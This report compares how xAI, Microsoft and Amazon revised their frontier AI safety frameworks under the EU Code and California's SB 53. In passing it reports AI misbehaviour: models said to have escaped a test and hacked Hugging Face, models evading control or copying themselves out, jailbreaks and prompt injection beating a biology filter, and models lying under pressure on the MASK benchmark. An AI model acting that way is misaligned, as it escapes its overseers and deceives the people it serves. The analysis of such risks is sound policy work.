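# How xAI, Microsoft and Amazon revised their AI safety frameworks after the EU Code and California's SB 53 took effect

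## The three frameworks and the laws that reached them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could cause harm on a mass scale, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives nearly the same definition and adds that legislation now uses these policies as a source and point of reference.

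Most frameworks depend on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability, or test results, that trigger a safeguard or bar release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, classifies a model as "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it meaningfully helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, make and deliver a known weapon. Microsoft then has to review the model further and add protections before releasing it.

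METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR sorts their contents into nine elements. Some concern danger and protection, such as the thresholds and the security of model weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Others concern procedure: how often the company tests, when it would halt a release or stop development, who inside the company answers for the policy, and how the policy may change.

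xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are three of the twelve. Microsoft and Amazon train models of their own alongside much larger cloud businesses. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models. SpaceX has since acquired it, and it became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported. The latest of its frameworks came out just before that, so they all carry the name xAI.

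### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

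*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, also set out what such a framework should contain. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a promise too vague to check would fall short of this voluntary standard.

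The signatories accepted that their approaches might evolve, and they committed to being open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". This commitment is older than either of the laws described below, and a company breaks it by replacing its framework without explaining why.

Nobody could enforce these commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the British announcement that they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", which is roughly what happened.

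Microsoft and Amazon published finished frameworks in February 2025, while xAI published drafts. METR (2025) listed xAI's document as "xAI's (Draft) Risk Management Framework" in the March edition of its survey. It remained a draft until August, when xAI released the finished version with its first model card (a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards). The critic ailabwatch wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had "finally published" the framework.

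The Seoul promise covers halting both development and release. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting a release in all three frameworks, but conditions for halting development only in Microsoft's. A company cannot narrow a commitment it never wrote down, so the fair baseline for a revision is the company's own previous text. A gap between that text and the Seoul promise is a separate complaint.

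### The EU's rules and the Code

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers have extra duties if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a rough legal measure of the model's size.

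It is unclear how many companies the 10^25 FLOP threshold will cover. The experts who chaired the drafting of the rules' safety chapter wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

That chapter is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, while other companies have to prove it some other way. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns severe risks. From here on, "the Code" means that Safety and Security chapter.

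*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft as full signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Because all three companies accepted the same safety chapter, any differences between their safety frameworks need another explanation.

Under the Code, a signatory commits to create a framework, carry it out, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. This notice goes to a regulator, whereas the Seoul companies had promised to give their reasons to the public.

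The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its powers to demand information, examine models, order corrections and impose fines began on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

That date held, although EU lawmakers moved other deadlines near it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus. Lawmakers reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers hurried it through so that the new deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems would take effect before the old ones fell due on 2 August. Rules for certain high-risk systems now wait until December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from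 August 2* (2026). The general-purpose model duties and the AI Office's enforcement powers did not change, as the law firm Cooley confirms. The Omnibus gave none of the three companies extra time for its safety framework.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Company documents usually call it the TFAIA. It applies automatically to developers above a certain size, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the two tests. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

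SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. METR quotes the statute as requiring such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and post on its website a "frontier AI framework". Before 2026, a company that ignored its own policy risked embarrassment. Because the law now requires compliance, a company that departs from its published framework also runs a legal risk, which depends partly on how much it chose to promise.

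It is unclear whether SB 53 binds all three companies. Microsoft and Amazon easily meet its revenue test, so whether it covers them depends on the size of their training runs. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to do so soon. Microsoft names SB 53 among the laws that determine which of its models get tested.

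The California and EU regimes also define danger differently. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Code's systemic risks overlap with these but also include large-scale harmful manipulation of people, which SB 53 does not list separately. A framework written for only one regime could therefore miss risks that the other covers.

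California's dates have not moved either. The main duties have been in force since January 2026, and some reporting by state bodies is due to begin by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, July 2026). Recent pressure has been for a stricter law. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) was still advising the state on basic matters such as how detailed frameworks should be. Companies that revised their frameworks in late 2025 or early 2026 therefore did so before anyone had worked out what the law required in practice.

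New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of the same type, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses this conflict.

### The published versions

xAI has revised its framework most often. It replaced the drafts with xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August 2025, and four months later brought out xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), whose new title closely follows the term in SB 53. The version now current is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June 2026. Microsoft has revised its framework once.

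| Date | Company | Document | Place in the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, two drafts | Seoul deadline |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Seoul deadline |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Seoul deadline |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, first version not marked as a draft | 18 days after the EU duties began |
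| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 2 days before SB 53 took effect |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, revised | The month after SB 53 took effect |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, rewritten | 33 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began |

Amazon has a single row. METR's December 2025 survey, which covered several other companies' updates, still quoted Amazon's framework under its original title and without a version number. By contrast, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's equivalent policy since September 2023.

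The dates alone might suggest that the laws drove the revisions, and for two of them there is stronger evidence. xAI states in its December 2025 text that the framework complies with SB 53. Microsoft describes its February 2026 version in the change log as a one-year update following the Code, SB 53 and New York's law. The timing of xAI's August 2025 version is weaker evidence, because xAI already owed a finished framework under the Seoul commitments. All four later versions came out before the European Commission could enforce anything, so any fear of a European fine would have been about future enforcement.

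### What a revision can do

A revision prompted by a law does not necessarily make anyone safer. If a company promises to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before release, and now also tests before its own staff start using the model, it has added a safeguard. If it keeps the same test but describes it in SB 53's terms, with a heading for each item in the statute, the new wording may help a regulator but does not change the risk. If it changes "we will test" to "we may test", it has weakened a promise that others could have held it to, even if its engineers still run the test every time.

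A single revision can strengthen some parts of a framework and weaken others. A longer document that covers more risk categories may still promise less where the old version was most specific, so judging a whole framework is of little use without comparing the versions commitment by commitment.

A company may also have left its public framework unchanged, which is hard to interpret. It may have judged that the text already met the new rules, or it may have neglected the document. It may also have changed what it does, or what it tells the AI Office, without posting a new version. Even a revised framework cannot establish adherence, which is whether a company does what its framework says. Checking that requires looking at the models the company released and the tests it ran on them.

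## How to tell a new safeguard from a change the law required

A reader has to know what a law requires before attributing a change in a framework to it. SB 53 and the Code share much of their vocabulary but work differently. SB 53 requires a company to publish its approach and follow it. The Code specifies in much more detail what the approach must be, but most of the resulting documents are shared only between the company and the AI Office.

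### What SB 53 requires

The central provision is the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which has no connection with the EU's Code despite the name. Under it, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
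3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a fresh public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
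8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, gives "critical safety incident" its own definition. The term covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and death or injury from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

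The list only requires a company to describe how it approaches each matter. It doesn't set how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back, or require the company to hire outside testers. On a plain reading, a company could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it consults third parties where it thinks this useful. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* likewise criticizes SB 53 as mere "disclosure of intentions" and contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier, vetoed California bill that would have prohibited some releases and required audits.

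The law sets a low minimum, but it also binds a company to whatever it promises beyond that. SB 53 can therefore explain why a framework gained a heading on third-party testing in early 2026, but not why the company wrote "every model" under that heading instead of "some models". The company chose that wording and deserves the credit or blame for it.

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text "and a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The act's definitions don't include "material modification", so the company first decides whether it must justify a change. The duty began on 1 January 2026, so California required no justification for changes made in 2025. The Seoul promise to explain changes publicly already applied that year, but nobody could enforce it.

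A separate rule forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are carrying out and complying with their framework. The rule does not apply to statements that were made "in good faith" and were reasonable under the circumstances.

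Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty if it makes a forbidden statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The smallest company that could count as a large frontier developer would have revenue just above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation would be about 0.2% of its annual revenue. The section gives no rule for counting violations, so it is hard to say what a long-running breach would cost.

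The good-faith exception covers a company's statements, but not a failure to comply with its framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and its staff honestly overlook one. If the company then reports that it has followed its framework, the exception may protect it from a penalty for that report, but it does not protect it from a penalty for missing the test.

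### What the Code requires

The Code contains rules about substance as well as disclosure. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights.

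For each of the four risks, the Code requires each signatory's framework to set out measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. The framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier calls for and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary company, gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches the sample cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to secure its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that the Code does not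 prescribe these particular tiers and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

A signatory uses the tiers to decide whether to proceed with a model. It must justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and must add a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. It then "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if it finds the risks acceptable. SB 53 has no equivalent condition. A company subject only to SB 53 must describe how it reviews risk before a release, and its own framework determines what happens if the review goes badly.

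Under the Code, each signatory must write a security goal that names the attackers it means to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes the outside groups as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models that copy themselves out of the signatory's systems. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

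The Code's rules on updates are stricter than California's. Every update needs a version number and a date as well as the changelog. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff are not following it. The reassessment must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. That list would be useful to outsiders, but the Code does not require the company to publish it.

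The two regimes differ most on publication. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full framework, but the company must publish a version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Even then, a summary is enough, and the company may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information.

| Information | Under SB 53 | Under the Code |
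|---|---|---|
| The framework | Public; the company must describe and justify any redactions | Unredacted to the AI Office within five business days; public summary only where necessary |
| Reasons for changing it | Public within 30 days of a material change | In the changelog, which goes to the AI Office with the framework |
| Risks and test results for a new model | Public summary no later than release | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary only where necessary |
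| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Inside the report on each model |
| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

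For a company under both regimes, then, California's law usually determines what the public sees. If a number disappears from a published framework, the Code is a poor explanation, because it requires measurable tiers. But the Code may explain why the number is now in a document that only the AI Office holds. California's law gives a large frontier developer less room to do this. The developer must publish the framework it complies with, and if it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

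### Comparing two versions

The first step in sorting the changes is to split both versions of a framework into commitments. A commitment is any passage, from half a sentence to a whole paragraph, that describes what the company does or will do, and when. Each commitment in the old version gets its own row in a table, and the reader searches the entire new version for its counterpart. Commitments in the new version with no match in the old one also get rows.

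METR has done something close to this with its own template. It set the August 2025 version beside a November version that takes SB 53 into account, with a key that shows whether text comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. The November version has a new section on reports about internal use, which SB 53 requires, and another for the changelog, which the Code requires. METR warns that the template is not what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements" and that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. METR introduced the idea of these policies, and it evidently thinks a company could draft one around both laws and still leave risks too high.

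With the rows in place, the reader compares each pair on seven points.

The verb usually matters most. "Will" and "only if" bind a company, "may" leaves it free, and "aims to" or "plans to" leaves it almost as free. The present tense is harder to classify. When xAI wrote in August 2025 that it "regularly evaluates" its benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), it described a practice without quite promising to continue it. Since January 2026, however, a large frontier developer has run a legal risk by publishing such a sentence if it is untrue, because SB 53 bans misleading statements. A sentence with "may" carries little of that risk because it can hardly be untrue. The same xAI document introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", so a reader has to check whether the later sentences on each threshold are firmer.

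Numbers are easier to compare, but only if they measure the same thing. A 5% limit on one test is not necessarily stricter than a 10% limit on another. The scope of a promise also needs checking, because "all models" may have become "frontier models", and a rule about chemical and biological weapons may now cover only biological weapons.

Trigger and frequency determine when the duty arises. A promise to test before every release may require more or less testing than a promise to test once a year, since a company might release five models in a year or none. The decision-maker is the person or body that judges whether the company has met its own standard. If the old text named a board committee and the new one refers to "appropriate review", the company still promises a review but no longer says who is accountable for it. Disclosure covers whether the company promises to tell anyone the result,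 and whether that means the public, a regulator or "relevant audiences".

Each row then needs a verdict, based on comparing what the company could do that would break the old commitment with what would break the new one. If some conduct breaks only the new text, the company has added a safeguard. If some conduct breaks only the old text, it has narrowed its promise. If the wording or place has changed but exactly the same conduct breaks both, the company has reformatted the commitment. If nothing has changed, the verdict is "unchanged". A single edit can both add and narrow. For example, a company might extend its tests to cyberattacks while moving from "every model" to "major models". That row should get both verdicts, because a net score would hide the fact that the company did both.

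A change can be both a new safeguard and a response to a legal requirement, so whether a law required it belongs in a separate column. For example, item ten of California's list requires a company to address the risks of using its models in-house. If a company that never checked for those risks now promises to check before each wide internal rollout, it has added a safeguard because a law required it to address the subject. The safeguard protects people just as much as if the company had added it voluntarily.

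The legal column records whether the law required the specific content, required the topic but left the content to the company, or required neither. Most SB 53 entries will be of the second kind, because the act mostly specifies topics. The reader should also confirm that the law applied to the company when it made the change, which is hardest for California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI "and others" as developers under the California and EU rules, without naming Microsoft or Amazon. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether SB 53 applied, because its 10^26-operation threshold counts later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run.

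It also helps to know what companies were doing before any law applied. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's survey, every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, already had capability thresholds. A framework that adds a "Thresholds" heading in 2026 may therefore only be relabeling an existing practice. Some companies are open about documenting what they already do. OpenAI wrote its own *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's has the same title) to document its "current technical and organizational processes", and designed it to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. Such text can be accurate and useful to a regulator without committing the company to anything new.

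Unchanged rows also matter when judging a company, because a commitment can gain legal force without being reworded. From 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer that had promised in 2025 to test each model before release could face a penalty for skipping the test, even if it had not edited its framework.

### A worked example: from 100 deaths to 50

xAI's framework became stricter between August and December 2025, judging only by the casualty threshold. In August xAI wrote that it would "particularly focus" on user requests that posed a risk of more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damages. In December it wrote that "we particularly focus on requests that pose a Catastrophic Risk". A footnote quotes SB 53's definition, which uses a figure of 50 people and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the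 new casualty threshold but not the old one.

The other points of comparison are less flattering.

| Point | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Particularly focus" | "Particularly focus" |
| Number | Over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damages | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| Scope: how likely | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" | "Foreseeable and material" |
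| Scope: what kind of event | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| Trigger, frequency, decision-maker, disclosure | None attached to the figure | None attached to the figure |

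The casualty figure describes the dangers xAI focuses on, and focusing on a danger does not commit xAI to any particular action. The sentence just before the figure says that xAI's models "apply heightened safeguards" when a prompt poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That sentence has no casualty figure, and its wording did not change from August to December, apart from the framework's new initials. Neither version required xAI to estimate expected deaths to decide whether the safeguards applied.

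xAI's rules for releasing a model did not depend on the figure either. They set limits on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and on how often it may lie in a test of honesty, and both limits stayed the same. So did the exception that lets xAI relax its refusals for users it has vetted.

The new definition also covers different events. If a person directed Grok at every step of an attack on a power grid and 200 people died, the attack would clearly have fallen within xAI's stated focus in August. It would fall outside SB 53's definition, which covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The new text adds murder, extortion and theft by a model acting on its own, and models that evade control, none of which the old sentence mentioned. A smaller problem is that xAI applies the definition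 to a single user request, although the statute describes a risk that arises from what a developer does with a model. It is not obvious how anyone would decide whether one request poses a "Catastrophic Risk" in that sense.

The law column is easier to fill in than usual, since xAI cites the statute and quotes its definition. SB 53 did not require this edit, though. Item two of the list requires a company to describe its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but not to name the requests it focuses on, let alone drop a figure it already had. xAI matched the act's wording in the most direct way and removed the old figure.

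The row is best classified as "reformatted". The focus became wider in some ways and narrower in others, but it is hard to imagine conduct that would violate either sentence. If xAI had added that its models must refuse any request posing such a risk, or that it would not release a model until outside testers had looked for such risks, the lower figure would have changed what xAI had to do, and "added" would have been the right label.

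Nothing else in xAI's framework suggests that the lower figure led engineers to prepare for smaller attacks. Both versions list the same four benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and restrict the models' help with the same steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. The lower figure might still have had that effect, since a stated priority guides which dangers engineers spend their time on, but some trace of it should then appear elsewhere in the document.

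In a comparison of company policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that xAI quantifies "catastrophic malicious-use events" with thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage. That was a reasonable summary of xAI's wording, but it gave the old figure too much weight. The figure triggered no safeguard and barred no release, so it did not function as a threshold. By June 2026 xAI had removed the casualty figure and SB 53's definition altogether. A reader who counted the December figure as a gain would have to count its removal as a loss, though no safeguard had ever depended on it.

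### Common mistakes

The casualty figure is an example of how easily a longer text can be mistaken for a stronger one. The footnote with SB 53's definition adds well over a hundred words to xAI's framework but no duty that the statute did not already impose, so measuring progress by length or number of headings would wrongly count it as an improvement.

Scoring whole documents carries a milder form of the same danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades each company against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but it is less suited to judging revisions, because a company can raise its total score while dropping its one firm limit.

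Moved passages cause the opposite error. In METR's template, the section on when to carry out assessments moved from the end of the risk assessment chapter in August to the start of it in November. A reader going page by page would record a deletion and an addition, and could easily miss changes to the wording. Treating a reworded passage as only moved can also make a company look better than it should. In June 2026, xAI moved its statement that it "employs tiered availability", meaning that it gives some users fewer features than others, to a different section and changed it to something that xAI "may" do. A reader who searched for the key words and marked the passage as moved would have missed that change.

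Wording is better evidence than dates, which are easy to collect but also easy to misread. xAI's August 2025 framework came out 18 days after the EU's duties began, but its figure of one hundred deaths was already in the draft that xAI (2025) published in February. When xAI later changed the figure to 50, it cited SB 53 and quoted the act's definition in full, which leaves little doubt about the source. A new title is weaker evidence. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 replaced the bill's term "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", so a company that adopts the new phrase afterwards is probably following the act. Even then, the law may have prompted only the title and the layout, and the company may have changed its tests because it had a more capable model to release.

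The AI Office may hold a fuller version of a company's framework than the public does, so a promise that disappears from the company's website may survive in the regulator's copy. Such a row still counts as "narrowed", but that verdict covers only the public promise. Outsiders can no longer check the company against it, and California's Attorney General can no longer point to it in the published text. The company can clear up doubt about why it removed the promise by publishing the changelog that the Code already requires it to write.

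## xAI's August and December 2025 versions

xAI's August 2025 framework was its first to apply to a model that people could already use. The two drafts from February 2025 had a narrower scope, since xAI expected them to cover "future models not currently in development". That left out more than it might seem. In a later disclosure about its training data, xAI wrote that Grok 4 began training around September 2024, five months before the drafts. Grok 4 therefore fell outside them, although it did not come out until July 2025. Grok 4.1, which began training around May 2025, is the first model on xAI's list that they would have covered.

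xAI had also promised in February to publish an updated version within three months. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that xAI had missed its deadline, which a watchdog group called The Midas Project had pointed out. xAI then released Grok 4 without a system card, the equivalent of a model card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. For more than a month, xAI's most capable model was on the market with neither a framework that covered it nor a safety report. xAI finally published both on 20 August.

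The August framework came out 18 days after the EU's duties began, but it doesn't mention the EU or the Code. The closest thing to a reference is in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), where xAI notes that Grok 4 was available to customers "including in the EU". xAI's own missed deadline would explain the framework's timing just as well as the EU's duties would.

### From the drafts to August

xAI edited the drafts instead of starting again, and it left a trace of this in the August numbering, where the last headings jump from 4 to 6. xAI had deleted a section about identity tags for AI agents and hadn't finished renumbering the rest. The changes of wording below are therefore probably edits that somebody chose to make, and not accidents of writing a new document from scratch.

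| Commitment | February drafts | August 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, including Grok 4 | Added |
| Numerical limits | Eleven placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" | Two figures in force | Added |
| Effect of missing a limit | Safeguards are "adequate only if" results are within the thresholds | The need for some safeguards "may depend" on results | Narrowed |
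| Attacks on safeguards | xAI "will" have internal and outside testers try to break them | xAI continually evaluates resistance to attacks, with no promise of outside testers | Narrowed |
| Internal use | xAI intends to have safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment" | No counterpart | Narrowed |
| Imminent threat of serious harm | xAI "would" take four listed steps | xAI "may" take them | Narrowed |

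The last row shows the clearest loss. In February xAI wrote that it would temporarily shut a system down if it determined that letting it run would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". In August xAI kept the condition but wrote that it "may" shut the system down. If xAI reached that conclusion and left the system running, it would break the February commitment but not the August one. xAI made the same edit to the steps on notifying law enforcement, cutting off users and reviewing the event afterwards.

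xAI also loosened its rules on who may get dangerous answers. In its second February draft, xAI added an exception for information that is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The August version keeps this exception and adds large enterprise customers under contract to the examples of trusted users.

On balance, the August version bound xAI more than the drafts had, because its two new numerical limits applied immediately. Most of what xAI gave up had never applied to a model on the market, and it is hard to hold a company to a draft. How much more the August version bound xAI depends on what the two numbers mean.

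### Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions

xAI built a private set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Some are benign and some are restricted. The restricted ones presumably concern the steps that xAI blocks in making a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and laboratory methods. xAI's criterion for deployment was that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

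This measures what a user can get out of the product, whereas most of the placeholders in the drafts were scores on tests of knowledge. The example limit for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work, was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best language models already scored 35.4%. If xAI had applied the example limits to what its models knew, it could hardly have released a competitive model. It may have meant scores with the safeguards switched on, but the drafts are unclear. Limiting the answers is the better design, because a model that knows a lot of virology is dangerous to sell only if it will share the dangerous parts. ailabwatch's review of the framework is scathing, but it calls this part of the plan "on the right track but not effective".

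xAI didn't say how the questions are asked. ailabwatch points out that the 5% limit could apply with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get around safeguards. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's filter for restricted biology missed 3% of direct requests, which is within the limit. It missed 20% of requests that used prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the system's instructions, which is four times the limit. The comparison is rough, because these results are for the filter alone, and the model may refuse some of the questions that get past it.

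An average also doesn't show which questions the system answers. If 4% of the restricted questions concerned one pathogen, a system that answered all of those and refused everything else would pass, even though it would be a good guide to that pathogen. Persistent users are also a problem because, as ailabwatch argues, it doesn't matter that most jailbreaks fail if someone finds one that works every time.

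Outsiders can't check the result because xAI hasn't published the questions, and the Grok 4 model card doesn't give an answer rate for them. The card does list a 0% answer rate for a different set, but those requests show clear criminal intent and are easier to recognize than a technical question about growing a virus.

The limit doesn't cover cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons either. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to refuse requests with clear criminal intent, on the grounds that outside assessments had found the models less capable than a human professional. For nuclear and radiological weapons, xAI argued that it had not trained its models on secret information and that governments control the materials.

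### Fewer than 1 in 2 lies on MASK

For loss of control, meaning a model acting against its developer's or user's wishes, xAI chose a test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 1,500 cases, 1,000 of them public. Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, is a co-author.

Each case pairs a pressure prompt, which puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, with neutral questions that establish what it answers without that pressure. In an example that ailabwatch quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The neutral question asks only whether living woolly mammoths can be found there. If the model gives a consistent answer to the neutral questions, the researchers treat it as the model's belief.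 They count a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of cases. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies but stay in the total. A model could therefore lie in 499 of the 1,000 public cases, evade in 300, answer honestly in 201, and still meet xAI's limit.

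Most leading models would have met xAI's limit of less than 50%. Ren and colleagues published lying rates for ten of them, from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's own Grok 2, and eight were below 50%. By 19 September 2025, a month after xAI set the limit, about three-quarters of the scores on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard were below it, and the best models lied in less than 5% of cases. The leaderboard uses a private set of questions, so its scores are only roughly comparable with xAI's. The limit came from the February drafts, where "<50%" was an example beside a placeholder. Grok 4 scored 43% when xAI put the limit into force, and six days later xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported 71.9% for a coding model that xAI released anyway.

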